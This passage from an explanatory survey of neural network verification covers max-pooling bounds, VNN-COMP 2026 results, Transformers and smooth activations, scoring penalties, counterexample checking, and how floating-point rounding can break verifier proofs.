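MaxLin's upper function is a straight line that rises from uj to ui as ci goes from its lower to its upper bound. It is valid because no other input exceeds uj, and max(ci, uj) is convex in ci, so it never rises above the line joining its endpoints. MaxLin uses the input whose range has the highest midpoint as the lower function. In the example this gives c2 ≤ d ≤ 1 + c2/2, so the upper function is one face of the hull.

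MaxLin's stated aim is to keep the maximum of the upper function low. Over the box, the maximum of 1 + c2/2 is 2, compared with 7/3 for (c1 + 2c2 + 2)/3 and 3 for c1 + c2. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the bound is *block-wise tightest*, meaning that it minimises the volume for a ReLU layer and the following pooling layer taken together, provided that the ReLUs use the upper edges of their triangles.

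They credit this property for the improvement over Ti-Lin, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. All three upper functions in the example equal 1.5 at the centre of the box, (0.5, 1), so they are equally good by the neuron-wise criterion. They are also equally good by the block-wise criterion, because the upper edge of a ReLU maps the centre of its input range to the centre of its output range. MaxLin's bound always meets the older, neuron-wise criterion. At one corner of the box d is ui and at the opposite corner it is uj, so no linear upper function can be lower than their average at the centre. If Ti-Lin's bound also meets this criterion, the gain must come from MaxLin's choice among tied bounds.

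The gain was large on some networks and small on others. Xiao and colleagues used ten images per network to search for the largest pixel change that each method could prove safe. On a five-layer MNIST network, the average was 0.0129 for CNN-Cert, 0.0182 for Ti-Lin and 0.0271 for MaxLin. On a network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, MaxLin's value was only 4% above Ti-Lin's. All three methods took about the same time. Another tool, 3DCertify, computes a list of upper functions for each pooling unit and picks the best. MaxLin was up to five times as fast as 3DCertify, and its proven changes were larger on 10 of 11 networks, but by less than 7% on all except one.

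MaxLin never splits, so it is incomplete. Xiao and colleagues still report that, on one set of benchmark networks, it proved more images robust than α,β-CROWN did, and in less time. Their comparison predates the current version of α,β-CROWN, which supports max-pooling in its bound propagation, according to Ladner and colleagues.

### Results on max-pooling benchmarks

Four benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 contain max-pooling. Each cell in the next table gives the number of properties proven and the number of counterexamples found, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

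| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18; 0 | 16; 0 | 15; 0 | NeuralSAT 15; 0 |
| CCTSDB | 39 | 11; 28 | 11; 28 | 11; 28 | NNV 11; 28 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0; 36 | 0; 22 | 0; 1 | – |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 0; 6 | 0; 6 | 0; 6 | n2v 0; 6, NNV 0; 2 |

α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 108 problems, but only 29 of its answers were proofs. A counterexample shows that a tool can run the network and search for bad inputs. It does not show that the tool can bound a pooling layer well.

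VGGNet16 provides the strongest evidence that tools can prove properties of networks with max-pooling. It is a standard image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, made of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them, and the time limits average 20 minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Five other tools were listed as entering the benchmark but are missing from its results, which omit tools that timed out on every problem. The network is much larger than the MNIST network on which Planet took minutes to hours. But a small enough change leaves most ReLUs stable and most pooling units with one possible phase, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard these 18 problems are.

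The CCTSDB networks have about 100,000 parameters and only two inputs that can vary. Because so few inputs vary, splitting the input ranges works well whatever types of layers the networks contain. The single Collins Aerospace network has 1.2 million inputs, and all six of its properties are false.

### Layers that are already linear

Several common layers need no new method because they are linear once training has ended:

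- A *convolution* applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Ehlers points out that, for a verifier, it is just a set of linear units that share some weights.
- *Average pooling* outputs the mean of its inputs, which is a weighted sum.
- *Batch normalisation* subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training these depend on the current batch of examples. Afterwards they are constants, so the layer only rescales and shifts each value.
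- A *residual link* adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one.

Adding these layers to a ReLU network does not affect completeness, but it can affect how tight the bounds are. Suppose the example network had a link that computes w = a1 − z1. The true range of w is [0, 2], since w is 0 when the ReLU is active and −z1 when it is inactive. Interval arithmetic treats a1 and z1 as unrelated and gives [−2, 4]. A backward pass adds up the coefficients from both routes from z1 to w before computing any bounds. The constraint a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 then gives w ≤ 1 − z1/2 ≤ 2, and a1 ≥ z1 gives w ≥ 0, so both bounds are exact.

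Current tools can handle large networks of this kind. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, residual links and batch normalisation. α,β-CROWN decided 160 of its 200 problems, proving the property in 127 of them.

### Other functions with phases

A *leaky ReLU* outputs z if z is positive and s·z if z is negative, where s is a small positive slope such as 0.1. It equals s·z + (1 − s)·max(z, 0), so every method for ReLUs also applies to it. Its relaxation is also a triangle, with 1 − s times the error of the ordinary ReLU's relaxation. A *clip* function limits z to a range such as 0 to 1 and has three phases. For the range 0 to 1, it equals max(z, 0) − max(z − 1, 0), the difference of two ReLUs. Complete verifiers remain complete for both leaky ReLUs and clip functions.

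The sign function outputs 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z. The three traffic sign networks use it because binary values reduce a network's size and the compute needed to run it. A sign unit has two phases, like a ReLU, and its output is constant within each phase. But the function jumps at z = 0, which causes three difficulties.

As long as l < 0 < u, the relaxation stays loose however tight the bounds are, because the convex hull of the graph includes every output from −1 to 1 at z = 0. A ReLU's triangle, by contrast, shrinks to nothing as either bound approaches 0.

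The jump also makes completeness harder to achieve. If the network outputs 1 at z = 0, the negative phase requires z < 0, but an ordinary linear program can only express z ≤ 0. Even after the search has fixed every phase, the linear program may therefore return a false counterexample with z = 0 and output −1. Solvers for logic and exact arithmetic, such as Yices, avoid this because they accept strict inequalities.

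Rounding matters more in a network with sign units than in a ReLU network. When z is near 0, a tiny error that would barely change a ReLU's output can change a sign unit's output by 2.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic sign properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so at most nine can be true. The lack of proofs is therefore only weak evidence that units with sign activations are hard to verify.

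### Functions without phases

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve with no linear pieces. It can't be split into a finite set of linear phases, so the argument that the search over phases is complete no longer applies.

A verifier can still enclose the curve between two straight lines. Each line is either a tangent or a chord between two points of the curve, depending on how the curve bends between l and u. Xiao and colleagues place Ti-Lin's tangents at the value of z that the original image produces, where this is valid, instead of at the middle of the range. They report larger proven changes than two earlier tools in 96.67% of their tests on S-shaped functions. The MaxLin experiments nevertheless went back to the bounds of VeriNet, one of those two tools, for these functions.

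Branch and bound can tighten the lines by splitting the range of z. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN does this through a method called GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. Instead of choosing a phase, GenBaB divides the input range of a nonlinearity and bounds each part separately. For a ReLU, a split at 0 is the same as choosing a phase. For a sigmoid it only makes the lines fit better:

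| Range of z | Average gap between the lines |
|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | 0.20 |
| [0, 4] | 0.14 |
| [0, 2] | 0.04 |
| [2, 4] | 0.02 |

On narrow ranges, halving the width cuts the gap to about a quarter. With exact arithmetic and a relaxation that enforces all the splits, the verifier can therefore prove any property that holds with a positive margin, given enough splits. If the margin is zero, it may keep splitting forever. The same can happen with input splitting on a ReLU network, but there the verifier can finish the proof by fixing phases instead, which it cannot do here.

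To avoid verifying smooth functions directly, Ehlers suggests training a network with them, replacing each with a piecewise linear approximation, and then training the resulting ReLU network a little further. A complete verifier can handle this new network, but proofs about the new network do not apply to the original.

*Softmax* turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. It does not change which score is highest, so when it is the last step of a classifier, a verifier that checks only the predicted label can leave it out. Ehlers notes that developers often remove it before deployment.

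Inside a *Transformer*, the verifier has to deal with it. A Transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of computed values, apply softmax to the results, and use these as weights for further values. Even the products are nonlinear, since both factors depend on the input. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, for instance, four linear inequalities enclose their product p:

- p ≥ 0 and p ≥ q + k − 1
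- p ≤ q and p ≤ k

At q = k = 0.5 the true product is 0.25, but these inequalities allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Splitting the range of q in half also halves the largest error. As with the sigmoid, the error never reaches zero on a range of positive width.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark with two small vision Transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. The networks have two and three layers, about 70,000 parameters each, and accuracies of 60% and 62%. The team replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the current input, with batch normalisation. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255. The team left out images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple CROWN-style method could verify.

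| Tool | Properties reported as proven, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT, a verification framework from the University of New South Wales, scored highest. α,β-CROWN also proved 123 of the properties, which leaves up to 77 that only ACT reported as proven. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the α,β-CROWN team had already removed the images with easy-to-find counterexamples and warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT solved only 49 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100, where most layers are linear or ReLUs, which is another reason to doubt its perfect result on Transformers.

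Tools do better on some other networks with smooth functions. In one benchmark, a network with ReLUs and sigmoids distorts an image of a digit and then classifies it. Six tools decided all 72 problems, proving 64 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 8. Another benchmark checks whether a ReLU network's predictions for running a power grid satisfy physical constraints that contain sines and cosines. The specification format could not express these functions, so the benchmark's developers added layers to the network that compute how far each prediction violates the constraints. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of the 69 problems and proved 62 of the properties.

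## What verifiers prove today, and how often they are wrong

VNN-COMP 2026 is the broadest recent test of the methods described so far. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools used a machine with a GPU, and three used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The 24 benchmarks that received votes from at least half of the participants formed the main track, with 3,373 problems. Six others formed an extended track with 245 problems.

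A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. Each benchmark counts equally, whether it has 12 problems or 1,080. The best tool on a benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proven | Counterexamples | Penalties |
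|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
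| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. Of the 209 it did not solve, 199 came from six image classification benchmarks. It lost points on only three benchmarks. Most of the loss, 38.5 points, came from the vision Transformers, where the scoring measured every tool against ACT's 200 doubtful proofs.

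The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and a language model writes the code. Vibecheck combines known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". Its result shows that a language model can implement published verification methods very well, but is weaker evidence of whether it can invent new ones. Bak had also written nnenum, so an expert was guiding the project. More than half of vibecheck's gap to first place came from the traffic sign benchmark, where it found fewer counterexamples than the winner.

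The totals cannot be used to measure progress since 2025, because the main track then had only 16 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems that year, according to Kaulen and colleagues. ACAS Xu shows clear progress over a longer period, since its ten properties have stayed the same. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than 110 hours for the first property alone. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Part of that gain comes from faster hardware.

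### What the proofs cover

We learn much more about a system from some proven properties than from others. One benchmark contains networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its properties allow between 2 and 16 inputs to change by up to 40%. Others require that the prediction move in only one direction as an input rises. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Another benchmark covers networks for video streaming and networks that predict where a database stores a record. For the database networks, the properties require the prediction error to stay within a limit. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in this benchmark.

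Other proofs cover very small changes. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves through a room and a network names the object in view. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A real robot's camera moves much further between two frames.

The SafeNLP benchmark shows how much the meaning of a result depends on the specification. One of its two networks detects when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other detects medical questions. The benchmark's developers wrote variants of each sentence, turned them into lists of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box containing all the points as the allowed inputs. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved 418 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. A proof covers every variant used to build the box, but a new variant may lie outside it, and a counterexample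 may be a point that no sentence produces.

### What splitting adds

SuperSimple only attacks the network and propagates bounds, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough estimate of what the search over phases contributes. SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. But SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and it is missing from the results of eight benchmarks, which omit tools that timed out on every problem. On the 16 benchmarks where both tools have results, SuperSimple proved 34% as many properties as α,β-CROWN, which proved 1,607.

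| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 121 | 120 |
| CORA (three image datasets) | 25 | 21 |
| Distribution shift (distorted digits) | 64 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 54 |
| SafeNLP | 418 | 161 |
| CIFAR-100 | 127 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 139 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are partly due to the α,β-CROWN team, which built these benchmarks, leaving out every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. Plain CROWN is one of SuperSimple's two proof methods. A third benchmark, on certified training, also favours hard problems. Without these three benchmarks, SuperSimple's share rises to 41%.

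Splitting does not explain all of the remaining difference, because α,β-CROWN also uses cuts, input clipping and a mixed-integer solver, and its GPU leaves more time to optimise slopes. The comparison therefore suggests that splitting accounts for at most about 60% of α,β-CROWN's proofs on benchmarks without such a filter. Splitting makes very little difference for the malware networks.

Finding counterexamples takes far less search. On the same 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 1,007, 93% as many as α,β-CROWN. It searches for them using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation and returns the input to the allowed region whenever it leaves.

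### Networks trained for verification

*Certified training* includes proven bounds in the training objective, so that the finished network is easier to verify. It makes many more ReLUs stable, as the networks of Tjeng and colleagues showed, but even these networks can be out of reach for a complete verifier. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of them and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

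| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proven correct and robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

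Verification timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The timeouts matter most for the two networks in the first rows. The standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't establish which network is more robust.

On CIFAR-10, the larger pixel change produced fewer timeouts. A larger change normally makes a given network harder to verify, but Kaulen trained a separate network for each ε. Training for a larger ε has to keep the bounds tight over a larger region, which probably leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. It also lowers accuracy, here from about 84% to 57%. The large CIFAR-10 network of Tjeng and colleagues was likewise easier to verify but a much worse classifier.

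For the competition, Kaulen selected ten problems per network: four that had taken α,β-CROWN less than 100 seconds, three that had taken it longer, and three on which it had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found all 11 counterexamples that the best tools found, but did not prove any properties.

### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

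The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and the larger ones are not consistently harder:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | 275 | 6 | 100% |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62% |
| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
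| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |

Even the smallest networks can be too hard for most tools. The Lyapunov benchmark asks whether a controller for a small drone always brings it back to a stable state. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 68 of its properties, and no other tool proved any. Five tools solved all 32 problems on the lattice networks, some of which are more than 200,000 times as large as the Lyapunov networks, because the lattice networks have only two inputs and input splitting works well on them. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the time limits average about 27 seconds for the Lyapunov problems and 20 minutes for VGGNet16.

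The Relusplitter benchmark changes the difficulty of a network without changing the function it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen take an existing problem and rewrite the network so that stable ReLUs become unstable. A simple case shows how this is possible. If z always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU just copies it. But z also equals

2 + max(z − 2, 0) − max(2 − z, 0),

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, their triangles allow the result to be off by 0.5 in either direction, whereas the original ReLU had no error. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck still solved all 120 problems in the benchmark, which include the originals for comparison. PyRAT solved 94 and Bright 82.

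### How often tools give wrong answers

The tools other than Agate gave about 24,000 correct answers in the main track and received 180 penalties, so fewer than 1% of their answers were wrong. The penalties include cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous, but the published totals do not count false proofs separately.

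Most of Agate's 955 penalties were probably of the less serious kind. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples before the tool wrote them out. On SafeNLP, Agate received 661 penalties, almost exactly the number of properties that are false. But the bug may not explain all 15 of its penalties on the power grid benchmark, where at most seven of the 69 properties can be false if α,β-CROWN's 62 proofs are right.

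SafeNLP also accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58. Without those 86, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on this benchmark instead of 0 and finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted five errors for NeuralSAT in the whole main track, and the two competition reports list the same version of its code. If the code was the same, new problems or stricter checks caused the increase. The 2026 rules no longer accept a counterexample that lies even slightly outside the allowed inputs. This change could explain many of the penalties, because attacks often end on the edge of the input box, where rounding can push a value just outside.

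Some errors lower a tool's score more than others, because a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero. Once a tool has lost all its points on a benchmark, further errors there have no effect. On a small benchmark, a single error can remove every point. For example, nnenum solved three of the 12 problems on safety certificates for control systems and got one wrong, which left it with no points.

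A verifier can also give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the best samples, and reports a property as proven if none of the outputs it reaches violates it. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these verdicts unsound. They still earned full marks on the lattice networks and on a benchmark of aircraft taxiing controllers. In 2025, 1,122 of SobolBox's "proven" verdicts counted as correct under the stricter of two scoring rules, and the tool received 55 penalties. NNV and n2v can also fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results do not show how many of their "proven" verdicts depend on it.

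### Checking counterexamples

When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample. They used to allow a small tolerance for rounding, but this can make opposite answers both look correct. The property y < 2.00005 holds for the example network, because the true maximum of y is 2. But if the checker accepts outputs within 0.0001 of a violation, the input (1, 0), which gives y = 2, passes as a counterexample. A tolerance on the inputs has the same effect, since x1 = 1.0001 gives y = 2.0002, which exceeds the bound.

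Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once without a tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001:

| Tool | Errors without tolerance | Errors with tolerance | "Proven" verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
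| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each additional error was a "proven" verdict contradicted by a counterexample that counted only because of the tolerance. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, since the property could hold by a margin of less than a millionth. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had reported a proof received a penalty. If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample avoided a penalty, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

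Opposite answers can therefore both earn points, and this happened at least once in a benchmark of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34 properties, while vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 results for 50 problems, so at least one property counted as both proven and violated. None of the three tools received a penalty. The likely reason is that a counterexample was valid only within the tolerance.

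The fixed program applies the same test to every tool, but its output is also rounded, so it does not show which answer is right.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier may round one of its own bounds to the wrong side of the limit, or the proof may hold in exact arithmetic but not for the network in use, which rounds its results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard searched for inputs that break the robustness claims of a complete verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues built networks designed to make such a verifier give wrong answers.

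A small extension of the example network shows how such a deception can work. Suppose the network also sends x1 on a detour that adds 100,000,000 in one layer and subtracts it again in the next. Call the result r, and let the output be

y = a1 + a2 + 10 · max(x1 − r, 0).

In exact arithmetic, r equals x1, so the last term is always 0 and y still cannot exceed 2. A backward pass confirms this bound, because the coefficients of x1 and the two large constants cancel. But networks often run with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 8 apart near 100,000,000. Adding a number between −1 and 1 to a constant that large therefore leaves it unchanged, and r comes out as 0. For x1 = 1, the network outputs 12 instead of 2.

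The order of operations can have the same effect. With 32-bit numbers, the sum x1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor works from left to right, but x1 if it combines the two large numbers first. The order depends on the software and the processor, and on some GPUs it can change from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's exact output even though the verifier calculates with rounded numbers. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network computes. They prove that interval arithmetic and its variants, which verifiers use to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. They also built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly.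 Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks like these, so the attack matters most when a buyer wants to verify a network from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny, so they can change the verdict only if the output comes very close to the limit. A proof with a margin larger than the rounding error would be safe, but this requires a proven bound on that error for the hardware and software in use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for proofs that rely on a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the output can change with the input.

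Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its number format. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software verification tools can do this. Earlier attempts had mixed results, and the tools do not scale well to large networks. Engineers therefore often assume infinite precision or rely on testing alone. According to the paper, the usual exchange formats for networks also leave out many details of the final program, such as numerical optimisations.

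PyRAT, one of the competition tools, has a guarantee against rounding errors that applies only on a CPU. In 2025 it ran on a machine without a GPU, but in 2026 its team chose one with a GPU, so the guarantee may not cover all of its latest results.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Because the right answers are usually unknown, most benchmarks can miss false proofs. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition test for them more directly.

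Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, much like the ones in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof. In a counterexample, the first output is at least 1, so every clause is true, and the second output is at most 0, so every input is exactly 0 or 1. The property is therefore true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 problems. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 39 of the 50 true properties.

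SuperSimple's results on this benchmark are suspicious. It received credit for 31 proofs, but sound bounds without splitting should not be able to prove any of these properties. As in the original hardness construction, setting every input to ½ makes every clause count as true, so the first output reaches 1. The triangle relaxation allows the second output to be 0 at the same point, so it contains a false counterexample for every formula.

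The most likely explanation is rounding. The true minimum of the second output is exactly 0, so if a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0000001, it wrongly concludes that no input meets the condition. It would then report the property as proven for every formula, which is correct only for the unsatisfiable ones. This fits SuperSimple's 14 penalties on this benchmark.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, uses networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. A tool that reports a property as proven because its attack failed will make mistakes here. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples at all. Of the 60 problems, five tools proved the same number of properties, 14, and the rest of the results differed widely:

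| Tool | Proven | Counterexamples | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it also gave no wrong answers, as expected of a sound verifier when it cannot decide. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers, more than any other tool, but its one wrong answer kept it from first place on its own team's benchmark.

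Ladner and colleagues did not yet use the known answers to judge the tools, but they plan to explore this for future competitions.
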